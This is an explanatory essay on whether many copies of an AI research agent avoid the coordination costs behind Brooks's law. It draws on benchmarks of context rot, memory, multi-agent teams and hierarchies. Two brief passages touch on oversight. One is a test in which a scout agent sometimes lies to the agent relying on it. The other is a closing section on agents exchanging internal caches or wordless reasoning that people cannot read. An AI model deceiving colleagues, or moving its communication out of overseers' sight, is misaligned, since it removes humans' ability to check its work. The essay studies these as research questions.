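# Whether AI researcher copies escape the costs that slow large human organizations

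## Brooks's law and the claim that copies escape it

Brooks's law says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, stated it in 1975, and people now use it as shorthand for the wider tendency of large groups to get less done per person than small ones. Whoever owns an AI system that does research can run many copies of it at once, and several writers have argued that the copies would lose far less than people do to training, communication and disagreement. If they are right, an organization with a great deal of computing power could put all of it into one very large research effort and avoid much of the slowdown that human organizations experience as they grow.

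### OS/360 and the man-month

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) drew the law from the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. He took over the project in 1964. At its peak, more than 1,000 people worked on it, including programmers, writers, machine operators, clerks and managers, and about 5,000 person-years of work went into it from 1963 through 1966. OS/360 came out late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. It did not perform well until several releases after the first.

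Brooks partly blamed the unit managers used for planning, the man-month, which is the work one person does in a month. Planning in man-months encourages managers to treat people and months as interchangeable. A job's cost is proportional to the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress isn't, unless workers can split the task and don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton.

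Brooks gives three reasons why adding workers to a software project does not shorten it proportionally. First, each new worker must learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work. This training can't be divided among workers, so the total training effort grows linearly with their number. Second, workers must communicate. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, a group of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and 1,000 people make 499,500, so a hundredfold increase in staff produces 11,100 times as many pairs. Meetings of three or more people add further coordination. Third, some work can't be divided at all. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned. He thought debugging was similarly hard to divide, and his rule of thumb gave half of the schedule to testing and only a sixth to coding.

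A worked example in the book shows how the causes combine. Three people are to finish a 12-person-month job in four months, but the first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them while the other two keep working. After that month, seven person-months of work remain for five people to do in one month.

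If we extend Brooks's arithmetic, five people would finish the remaining seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, at about month 4.4, while the original three alone would have finished at month five. So training makes the project miss its deadline, but the project would still finish earlier than it would have without the recruits. The rest of the gain is lost because the manager must divide the job again, into five parts instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. If the two recruits had already known the project as well as the people on it, the five could have done the nine person-months left when they joined in 1.8 months, just inside the deadline, but dividing the job again would still have wasted work and lengthened testing.

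Brooks introduced the law with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously" and never presented it as a measured regularity. The closest thing to a measurement in his book comes from Joel Aron of IBM, who studied nine large systems. Programmers produced about 10,000 instructions per person-year when there were very few interactions among them and among the parts of the system, 5,000 when there were some, and 1,500 when there were many. This nearly sevenfold difference cannot all be attributed to communication, because programs whose parts interact heavily are also harder to write. Brooks discussed similar figures from Bell Telephone Laboratories and admitted that he could not tell whether the complicated programs had needed more people or had become complicated because more people worked on them.

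Real projects of 1,000 people don't use all 499,500 possible links between pairs. Brooks thought the purpose of organization was to reduce how much people need to communicate, through division of labor and specialization. A strict hierarchy of that size, where everyone but the person at the top has one boss, has only 999 reporting links. But he called this tree structure a barely passable approximation of how people on a project really communicate, which is why committees and task forces form around it. Keeping documents current also takes work. Each OS/360 programmer had a copy of the project workbook, which was about five feet thick within six months, and somebody had to file about 150 pages of changes by hand every day.

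A small team would avoid most of this, but Brooks calculated that one would have been too slow for IBM. Ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, would still have needed ten years to write OS/360, even with another sevenfold gain from reduced communication. Large systems force a choice between efficiency and speed, which copying is supposed to remove.

### Diseconomies of scale in firms

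This is an example of what economists call a diseconomy of scale, a cost that makes output per worker fall as an organization grows. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why one big firm does not carry out all production, which would be hard to explain if size brought only advantages.

Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006), in *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?*, set out four such costs that the economist Oliver Williamson had identified. The best known is loss of control. A manager can take in only a limited amount of information, so a growing firm adds layers of management, and each layer distorts the information it passes on. If each layer kept 90 percent of what mattered in a message, about 53 percent would remain after six layers. The other three costs have more to do with motive. Senior managers in a large firm become less accountable to shareholders and the people below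 them, and start to serve their own interests. Pay depends more on tenure and position than on results. Specialized employees lose sight of the purpose of their work, so they become less committed to it.

Canbäck and colleagues tested the account by fitting statistical models to data on 784 large US manufacturers. The failures it describes grew with firm size and hurt growth and profitability, but economies of scale offset them, leaving only a weak net relation between size and performance. The data cover only one point in time, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, and the firms were manufacturers, not research laboratories. The choice to measure size by number of employees is still relevant to AI copies, since the researchers made it partly because they expected diseconomies to come from "human frailties".

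Whether copies escape these costs depends largely on whether the frailties behind them are specific to humans. A worker without personal ambitions would not need a bonus, but control is lost between layers because a single manager has limited capacity, and nonhuman managers can have limits too. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) extended Williamson's 1967 model of hierarchy by letting the quality of communication between layers change over time. Based on simulations, they conjecture that every hierarchy heads toward an irreversible loss of control. This result comes from a model, without data on real firms, but nothing in the mechanism requires the layers to consist of people.

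### What an AI researcher copy is

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model behaves. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto processors and gives it a context of limited length, which is the text and data available to it while it works. The same weights can run as many instances on different processors, each with its own context. An agent is an instance that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor. An AI researcher copy is an instance that does research and has the same weights as the other instances.

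Human staff cannot grow as fast as copies can. The notes to Brooks's book, in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, cite V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who estimated that a large project can add about 30 percent more people a year before the growth strains its informal structure. They also cite F. J. Corbató of MIT, who estimated that a long project must expect to replace 20 percent of its people every year. Copies don't resign, and an owner with spare processors can double their number in the time it takes to load the weights.

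Copies with the same weights start with the same skills and general knowledge, but they do not share what they learn afterwards. If one copy spends a day learning why an experiment failed, the explanation is only in that copy's context until the others receive it in a message or a file.

### From emulated minds to automated firms

The argument that copies would coordinate better than people predates current AI models. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) discussed emulations, software that reproduces a person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. An emulation's owner could save it at its most alert, start a copy whenever a short task came up and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman suggested that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks of under an hour. The copies would have to accept deletion, and he used the term "superorganism"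 for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

According to the paper, copies of one saved emulation would start out with the same loyalties, which their owner could test exhaustively. Deleting each copy after a limited time would stop experience from changing its values. Any number of copies could then work together without a legal system to enforce their agreements. Shulman made this argument for intelligent software in general in a January 2010 seminar, according to Oxford Martin School's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

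Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, listed copying, perfect cooperation, better communication and the transfer of skills as cooperative advantages. In his view, copies would misunderstand each other less because they would attach the same concepts to the same words. By contrast, he thought the largest shortcoming of human organizations was that they lose efficiency as they grow and that smaller interest groups inside them can capture their goals. He left open how far digital minds could realize any of these advantages.

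Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much larger audience. In a passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the inefficiencies that arise when members of a group want different things. He also imagines a billion copies of a program synchronizing their databases, so that each has whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. He says this would require a standard format for their memories, which the first brain emulations would not have.

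In January 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the argument to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*. His example is Google with its 30,000 middle managers replaced by copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which would all work from a single vision and have no private interests. A central model would absorb what the copies learned, and the copies would exchange their internal representations directly instead of talking, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Patel's essay concerns future systems that can do basically anything a person can, and he was 25 percent confident that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

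### Three claims

Arguments that AI copies escape Brooks's law treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. The first is that copies lose less time than human groups do to training, communication and conflict over goals. The second is that a group's output grows in proportion to the number of copies, so twice as many copies do twice as much research. The third is that a single large project therefore gains more from extra computing power than several smaller ones would.

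Shulman mostly argued that copies would coordinate more easily. He described the gain from always using a fresh, alert copy as something like a one-time flat multiplier on output. Such a multiplier makes each copy more useful but doesn't determine how total output changes when the number of copies doubles. Dwarkesh comes closer to claiming that output grows in proportion to the number of copies when he writes that the limit is no longer finding and training rare talent but "just compute".

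Copies can spend less time on coordination than people do and still fail to produce output in proportion to their number, as a toy calculation with Brooks's count of communication links shows. Suppose each worker spends a fraction c of working time keeping in step with each colleague. A group of n then produces n × (1 − c(n−1)) times the output of one person working alone. Let c be 1 percent for people and a hundred times less, 0.01 percent, for copies.

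| Workers | Pairs | Output at 1% per colleague | Output at 0.01% per colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 25.5 | 49.8 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.0 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | none | 900 |
| 5,000 | 12,497,500 | none | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | none | 1.0 |

The best group of copies is a hundred times larger than the best human group and produces about a hundred times as much. Beyond about 5,000 copies, however, each new one reduces total output. Up to several hundred copies, output is close to proportional to group size, so someone who tested only groups of that size might well conclude that Brooks's law no longer applied. These numbers are invented, and no sensible organization would have everybody keep up with everybody else. Hierarchies let groups of people or copies grow much larger before output falls, but they introduce the losses between layers that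 Williamson described.

Even if communication were free (c = 0), output would not grow in proportion to the number of copies. A job whose steps must be done in order takes as long with 10,000 copies as with one. Copies may also fall short for reasons unrelated to coordination, since identical weights may lead them to make the same mistakes or try the same ideas.

The one-project claim needs a further premise even if output is exactly proportional to the number of copies. If 1,000 copies do ten times the work of 100, then ten projects of 100 copies do as much work in total as one project of 1,000, and extra computing power adds the same amount wherever it goes. The single project pulls ahead only for some other reason. The obvious candidate is that rivals who keep their results secret solve the same problems several times over. Easy coordination removes an objection to merging but isn't by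 itself a reason to merge.

Dwarkesh does not extend the one-project claim to firms. Following Coase, he expects firms to grow much larger as internal coordination becomes cheaper. But a firm needs an outside measure of success to correct its plans, and in a market economy profit and loss provide it. A company that absorbed the whole economy would risk losing that check.

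## Training newcomers: what a copy knows when it starts

In Brooks's worked example, a project spends three person-months training two recruits before they contribute anything: one month from each recruit and one from the experienced worker who teaches them. A new AI researcher copy also has to catch up, because its weights may cover most of the published literature in its field but nothing about an experiment that failed last week.

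An operator can give a new copy either a briefing written for all newcomers or a duplicate of the context of an agent already at work. In the second case, which programmers call forking, the new copy begins with everything the first agent has read, tried and concluded. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) lists forking among the basic differences between agents and people. A fork is like a recruit who already knows the project as well as the veterans do, and the original agent spends no time teaching it.

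Dwarkesh points out that human organizations spend years teaching people their jobs because nobody can copy the contents of a brain. He expects a copied engineer to start with the original's judgment and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people struggle to put into words. He is right about know-how stored in the weights, but a copy has tacit knowledge about a particular project only if its context contains the material that the knowledge came from.

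### The price of a briefing

Models read text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A 200,000-token briefing is about 150,000 words long and takes a person ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. A thousand new employees would spend 10,000 hours reading it, or about five working years, before asking their colleagues any questions.

The cost of briefing a thousand copies depends on whether the system processes the briefing once or a thousand times. A model computes intermediate results for every token it reads and uses them when it writes. An operator can store these results and reuse them for other copies whose input begins with the same text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 per million for stored input, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price for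 five minutes and twice that price for an hour, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a list from shortly before Fable 5.2 came out.

If these rates still apply, a copy that reads the briefing as new text costs $1.60, and a thousand copies cost $1,600. With reuse, the first copy costs $2.00 because it also stores the results, and the other 999 cost four cents each, for a total of about $42.

An agent's model processes the whole context again at every step, and the customer pays each time, so a long briefing keeps adding to the bill. The table shows the cost for 1,000 copies, excluding the $3.20 charge for storing the text for another hour if it expires.

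| | One step per copy | 100 steps per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Without reuse | $1,600 | $160,000 |
| With reuse | $42 | $4,002 |

These are retail prices, and a developer that runs its own model on its own processors would probably pay less. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) explains that today's systems can reuse stored results only up to the first difference between two texts, so an operator must put the shared briefing first and each copy's own assignment after it.

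Brooks expected training effort to grow in proportion to the number of recruits. An experienced worker has to write a good briefing only once, however many copies there are, and the training effort that still grows with their number is small.

### What fits in a context

The largest context windows in common use hold about a million tokens. The OS/360 workbook was five feet thick after six months. A stack of paper that high has roughly 15,000 sheets, or about six million tokens at 300 words a sheet. A copy joining a project of that size, like a human recruit, can start with only part of the project's knowledge, and somebody must choose that part.

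Filling the context to the limit is also a poor idea, because models tend to get worse as text accumulates, an effect known as context rot. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on questions about a single sentence hidden in a long text, such as what writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. Performance on the same questions fell as the surrounding text got longer. It fell further when the text included near misses, such as advice from a college professor.

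Agents that have to gather their own information show the same decline. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on 15 office-type tasks, such as compiling a spreadsheet of final exams from course pages and emails, and varied only how much material they had to go through. When the material grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 72 to 21 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's from 96 to 15 percent. Part of Claude's drop occurred because its context held only 200,000 tokens, but GPT-5.2's held 400,000. Both models date from late 2025.

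A long record of failure seems to do particular harm. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, followed four models through long web searches. Long before the context was full, the models often gave up or gave a wrong answer that they had marked as doubtful in their own reasoning. They did so even on questions they got right in most other attempts, and more often when the context held many unsuccessful searches. Prompting them to keep looking made almost no difference. On one benchmark, GLM-4.7 ended 58.2 percent of its searches this way without the prompt and 57.8 percent with it.

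This is a reason to be careful with forking. A duplicate of an agent that has spent hours on dead ends starts with all of them in its context, and a fresh copy with a short briefing may do better. In the same study, another model's accuracy rose from 35 to 54 percent when it could delegate parts of the search to helpers that had their own contexts and returned only summaries, though it also made more than twice as many searches and page visits.

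Operators usually keep contexts short through compaction, in which the model replaces older text with a summary. Researchers disagree about how much this loses. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) compacted often enough to keep contexts typically between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens, and found little or no loss of accuracy across a broad range of long tasks. Their main tests used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that shortening the context made agents fail sooner, and attributed their decline to the number of dependent steps rather than the length of the text.

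Mittal's tasks were synthetic, such as tracking account balances through a series of operations, and most of the nine models were from 2024. The kind of task may matter as much as the age of the models, because a programming agent that forgets why it changed a file can reopen the file, while an agent that loses an account balance may have nowhere to look it up.

Devoto and colleagues' results also suggest that access to the originals is important. They let models decide when and what to summarize, and archived the original text so the models could reopen it. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on questions about US federal finances rose from 21 percent under automatic compaction to 56 percent. It reopened archived text after 19 percent of its compactions, so even a strong model's summaries often left out details it later looked up. The gain shrank as the limit rose, and Claude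 Opus 5.5 hardly used the feature. This favors giving newcomers a fairly short briefing and access to the source files over a briefing that tries to include everything.

### Notes, handoffs and memory

A copy that reads another copy's notes, like one that reads its own summary, lacks whatever was left out. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of an agent that writes tests for a program without knowing why another agent designed it that way. It compares a chain of such handoffs to a game of telephone. It recommends having the agent that builds a feature also test it, because that agent already has the context. A separate agent can still be used if it only runs existing tests and reports the results, since it needs little of the history.

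Good notes should make the next copy better at the job than the last. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests this by giving an agent a series of related problems in one environment. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names and inconsistent formats, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. An agent that works out these conventions early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables change and some of what the agent learned becomes false.

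The benchmark compares each system's score with experience to the same system's score when it meets every problem cold, and divides the difference by the room left for improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25 percent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of earlier problems in its context, averaged a gain of 25.4 percent over six fields. The same model with a notepad it updated itself reached 18.2 percent. A more elaborate memory system running on GPT-5.4 reached 8.6 percent, at the highest cost of any system in the test. Agents often kept their early wrong conclusions despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

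Newer models may do better, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, an October 2026 overview, still reports that agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. Keeping the full record worked best in the benchmark, but at some point that becomes impossible. The benchmark's tasks contained tens of problems, while a thousand copies would produce far more text in a day than any one of them could read.

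The copies would therefore have to condense what they learned, and the useful part is easy to lose. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that drew one to three short lessons from each task and then combined them into general guidelines. Reducing the lessons to a checklist lost most of their value, which came from one-off lessons about particular situations. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which notes that a model kept consolidating helped at first but eventually made it perform worse than it did with no notes.

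Giving every copy the same notes can also lead them to apply a lesson where it doesn't belong. In an example from *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent learns a repair rule from bugs at the boundaries of a range, and a shared memory then gives the rule to agents working on sorting problems. Human teams also misapply lessons, but a bad rule in a shared file reaches a thousand copies at once.

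### Learning once and sharing with all

The stronger version of the claim is that whatever one copy learns can go into the weights of all of them. Something like this already happens when developers train a model. Many machines hold the same weights, w, and each works on different examples. Machine i computes an update, gᵢ, which is a small change to every weight that would reduce the errors on its own examples. The machines then average their updates and all apply the result:

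new w = w + (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed all the examples for that step. Every machine ends up with the same weights, which reflect all of those examples. Training can also work when machines use slightly outdated weights.

Copies that train separately for a month can't necessarily be merged by averaging their weights. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and the right answer is four times the input. One copy learns a = 4 and b = 1, and another learns a = 1 and b = 4. Both are always right, but averaging their weights gives a = 2.5 and b = 2.5, which multiplies the input by 6.25. Machines that average after every small step avoid this because the next round of updates corrects any error in the averaged weights.

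Merging also has to preserve the different skills that copies have learned. If ten copies each learn something different, averaging them keeps only a tenth of each copy's changes. Adding the changes at full strength avoids this, but one copy's changes can then interfere with another's. Training a model on a new task tends to erode older skills for a similar reason, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Practitioners merge separately fine-tuned models, sometimes with useful results, but this is far from combining the experience of thousands of researchers without loss.

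A developer could instead have the copies send records of their work to a central system, which would train one model on the most informative ones. Every copy would then load the new weights. Dwarkesh suggests that his central model could also use summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the weights. There would be nothing to merge because only one set of weights would change, and each training run would serve every copy. The copies would still depend on notes between updates, and the training would have to add new knowledge without eroding the old. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that changes its weights, so their results are not evidence for or against this method.

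Sharing by either route is easiest while the copies remain identical. Dwarkesh also expects firms to distill the central model into specialists by training new, often smaller models to reproduce its abilities in one area. Because their weights would differ, these specialists could not simply apply each other's updates, and even their notes might not transfer. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a study, MemCollab, in which giving one model's notes to a different model could make it do worse than with no notes, because the notes contained the first model's habits along with facts about the task. MemCollab addressed this by extracting only the lessons that carried over between models. *Learning on the Job* also cites two studies, Trace2Skill and SkillOpt, which found that skills developed with one model remained useful to others.

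## Communication: what copies can tell each other and at what cost

A copy that has read its briefing must still keep up with what the others find out while it works. Brooks expected this work to grow fastest, because the number of pairs of members rises roughly with the square of a group's size. Copies read and write much faster than people, and copies of one model can exchange information in a form that people can't use. But each copy can hold only a limited amount of information in its context.

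### Messages, files and lead agents

Agents mostly communicate in text. An agent can write to one colleague, broadcast to everyone, or leave its findings in a shared file or on a forum for others to look up. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that most users start with a lead agent, which hands out tasks to helpers and combines the summaries they return. The weakness is that all news has to pass through the lead. If a helper checking a program's security finds a flaw that matters to one reviewing its design, the lead has to notice the connection.

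A shared file removes the bottleneck, but two agents may investigate the same lead without knowing it, or keep replying to each other's notes and use up tokens without making progress. Anthropic advises operators to set a time limit or a rule that stops the work when no new findings come in.

Explaining a task also takes an agent more effort, relative to doing it, than it takes a person. A one-hour meeting can save a human organization weeks of misdirected work. For agents, passing on context takes about as much effort as acting on it, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). An agent may therefore do better to finish a small job itself than to explain it to another agent.

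### The cost of everyone reading everyone

Suppose 1,000 agents each post 500 tokens an hour, about 375 words, to a forum that everyone reads. The agents write 500,000 tokens between them. Each must read the posts of the other 999, which come to 499,500 tokens, so the team reads about 500 million. In general, n agents that each post m tokens read

n × (n − 1) × m

tokens between them, and doubling the team roughly quadruples the reading.

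A person would need 25 hours to read one hour's posts, but agents can read fast enough to keep up, and the price is affordable. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, reading the posts once costs $4 per agent, or $4,000 for the team. If every agent's context begins with the same posts, the lower price for stored input cuts the team's bill to about $105, but each agent then has to start a new context every hour.

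The context window is the tighter limit. Two hours of posts would fill a million-token window and leave no room for the agent's own work, and context rot sets in well before the window is full. A thousand agents therefore can't all follow everything, however cheap reading becomes, so each needs a way to find the few posts that matter to it.

### Hierarchies and the loss between layers

A strict hierarchy, with its 999 links, greatly reduces the reading. Suppose each lead has ten agents under it and every agent sends its lead a 500-token report each hour. Each lead then reads 5,000 tokens an hour, and the whole team reads about 500,000, a thousandth of what the forum required. Instructions sent back down add to this, but the total stays roughly proportional to the number of agents.

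Reporting through leads saves tokens by leaving things out. Each lead condenses ten reports into one, so the agent at the top learns about the work of 999 others from 5,000 tokens. Most of what they did in that hour probably doesn't matter to it, but a lead has to decide what to drop without knowing what an agent in another branch needs. News from the bottom of one main branch crosses six links and passes through five leads to reach the bottom of another. If each link kept 90 percent of what mattered, as in the earlier example of managers, about half would arrive.

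Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, calculated when such losses defeat a hierarchy. In their simplest model, agents answer a yes-or-no question and send their answers up, and each lead passes on the majority answer. An agent's signal, μ, measures how much better it does than a coin toss:

probability of being right = (1 + μ) / 2

An agent that is right 55 percent of the time has μ = 0.1. If a message arrives reversed with probability ε, the signal shrinks by the factor γ = 1 − 2ε. Taking a majority strengthens it again. For three reports per lead with independent errors, the lead's signal works out as

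new μ = (3γμ − (γμ)³) / 2

When μ is small, each layer multiplies the signal by about 1.5γ. If fewer than one message in six arrives reversed, this factor is above 1 and the signal grows as it moves up the layers. Otherwise the signal shrinks, and adding layers of agents brings the answer closer to a random guess.

If 729 agents at the bottom of a six-layer hierarchy are each right 55 percent of the time and 10 percent of messages are reversed, the top agent is right about 64 percent of the time. If 20 percent are reversed, the top agent is right only 53 percent of the time, which is worse than one agent at the bottom. A single lead that read all 729 answers directly would be right about 95 percent of the time, even with 20 percent of them reversed.

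In this model, a hierarchy is useful only because one context can't hold every report. A million-token window has room for 2,000 reports of 500 tokens, so longer contexts allow flatter organizations if the lead can still use what it reads. The conditions are stricter when agents share errors. The researchers checked the theory in simulations built on its own assumptions. Real reports contain reasons and evidence, which can help a lead catch a mistake that a bare vote would hide.

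### Overhead in teams of up to nine agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. They used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. Teams and single agents had the same total token budget, so the tokens a team used for discussion were not available for the task itself. The table gives averages over all 260 combinations of model, task set and structure.

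| Structure | Turns per task | Extra turns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | none | 46.6% |
| Independent agents, outputs joined at the end | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Everyone debates with everyone | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Lead agent with helpers | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Lead agent, and helpers also talk to each other | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The best kind of team took more than three and a half times as many turns (rounds of reasoning and response) as a single agent and succeeded about one percentage point more often.

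Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can examine a company's filings, news and operations separately, a lead agent with helpers raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, whose steps depend on each other, every kind of team did worse than a single agent.

The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents:

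turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

A curve fitted to averages from small teams implies that doubling a large team would multiply its turns by about 3.3. The multiple would be 2 if coordination added no turns and 4 if every pair had to talk. This is weak evidence about a team of 1,000, which would be unlikely to let everyone debate with everyone. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, and gains from adding helpers to Gemini 2.5 Pro diminished after five.

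Agents running the same model still misunderstood each other. Failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at rates of 1.8 percent under a lead agent, 3.2 percent in all-to-all debate and 12.4 percent when helpers communicated with both a lead and each other. But a lead agent also helped its team keep track of facts. Errors from forgetting something already established occurred at a rate of 8.3 percent, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents.

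Kim and colleagues gave each attempt only about 4,800 reasoning tokens, so a few messages used up much of the allowance. Today's agents work for hours and can use several million tokens on a job, so a 500-token report matters much less. Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Newer models exceed that rate on many more tasks, so any remaining advantage for teams would have to come from harder tasks.

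### When each agent holds only part of the facts

In a large project, no agent has everything it needs in its own context. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by dividing a list of numbers or other data equally among 2 to 100 agents, which had to compute an answer that depended on all of it. The easiest of the 30 tasks, such as finding the largest number, only required one agent to collect a result from each of the others. Tasks of medium difficulty, such as running totals, required each agent to exchange results with its neighbors. The hardest, such as sorting the whole list, could require every agent to hear from every other.

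The researchers compared each team with one agent that received all the data at once, and expressed the loss as

loss = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

On the hardest tasks, for example, two agents succeeded 41 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for one agent, a relative loss of 49 percent. The table shows the losses for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

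| Agents | Collecting results | Exchange with neighbors | Exchange with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

The total amount of data grew with team size, so the single agent also did worse in the lower rows. With 50 agents' worth of data, it solved only 27 percent of the hardest tasks, but the 50 agents solved none.

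The agents often had the information but failed to use it. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 agents scored 88 percent on a measure that gives partial credit, but submitted the right answer only 62 percent of the time. In one run, an agent reported its result after hearing from 28 of 100 agents. In another, 100 agents that were supposed to agree on a checksum submitted 12 different values. Shared files did not solve the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 32 percent of the time with them and 40 percent with broadcast messages, while GPT-OSS-120B did best with messages to individual agents.

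The scoring was strict because every agent had to submit the complete answer. In a real project, one agent could compute it and the others could look it up. All three models date from 2025, and the researchers left out closed models because of their cost. The results show how badly communication between copies can go, but they provide little evidence about the best current models.

Anthropic's hidden-profile test is more recent and shows a large difference between models. Groups of four agents choose between two options in cases such as hiring or buying property. The facts that all four know favor the worse option, and the facts that would reverse the decision are divided among them. In a hiring case, all four might know the same two strengths of one candidate, while each knows a different strength of the better one. They discuss the case, then vote. Anthropic ran 400 discussions for each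 model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other Claude models only 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time.

Random guessing would have been right half the time, so with the weaker models discussion spread the wrong answer. Human groups make the same mistake because they tend to talk about what everyone already knows, and people with contrary facts don't mention them or give way once the others agree. Having identical weights doesn't remove this problem, because the missing facts are in the other copies' contexts. But the jump to 85 percent suggests that better models can largely overcome it, at least in groups of four choosing between two options.

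Copies also need to know when to doubt a message. In a related test, an agent had to choose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. A research colleague who is honestly mistaken creates a similar problem.

### Exchanging internal states

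In the firms Dwarkesh describes, copies avoid misunderstandings by exchanging internal representations instead of words. This is the strongest technical form of the claim that copies have a high-bandwidth connection, and researchers have built small versions of such a connection.

When a model reads a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model compares a query, computed from the current token, with the keys of earlier tokens and draws on the values whose keys match. Operators already store these keys and values, called the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing a shared briefing. A system can also place one agent's cache in front of another's, and the second agent then continues as if it had read everything the first one had. According to *Agent Primitives* (2026), this works because a model's next token depends on earlier text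 only through the cache. Both agents must have the same weights and number token positions in the same way. A different model has layers of different sizes and its numbers have different meanings, so sharing a cache with it requires a translator.

A cache is high-bandwidth in the sense that it contains a lot of data. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, each of the 28 layers stores 512 numbers per token, for a total of 14,336. Text needs only one number per token, the token's index in the vocabulary. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 500-token post takes up about 14 megabytes.

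For copies of one model, though, a cache adds almost no information to the text it came from, because a copy that reads the same text computes the same cache, apart from rounding. Sending the cache saves the receiver that computation and spares the sender from deciding what to put into words, but sending the full transcript would give the receiver the same information.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, went further by letting agents reason partly without words. Instead of choosing a token at each step, an agent feeds the output of its last layer back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps, and then passes its cache to the next agent. Under an assumption about how models represent ideas, the researchers calculated that such steps could be 236 to 471 times as efficient as text, but in tests the gains were smaller. In teams of four copies of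 one small model, with 3 to 14 billion weights, the method cut output tokens by 71 to 84 percent and ran about four times as fast as text. Average accuracy was only 2.8 to 4.6 percent higher than for teams that used text.

Even a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver learned anything from the sender. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested Zou's system by replacing the sender's cache with one from a different question, which should lower accuracy if the content matters. On grade-school math and science questions, which the receiver could attempt alone, the right cache raised accuracy over the wrong one by no more than 2.8 points, the average gain claimed for the system. On medical questions with one model, blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. So the receiver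 benefited from having a cache in front of its own, almost regardless of which question it came from.

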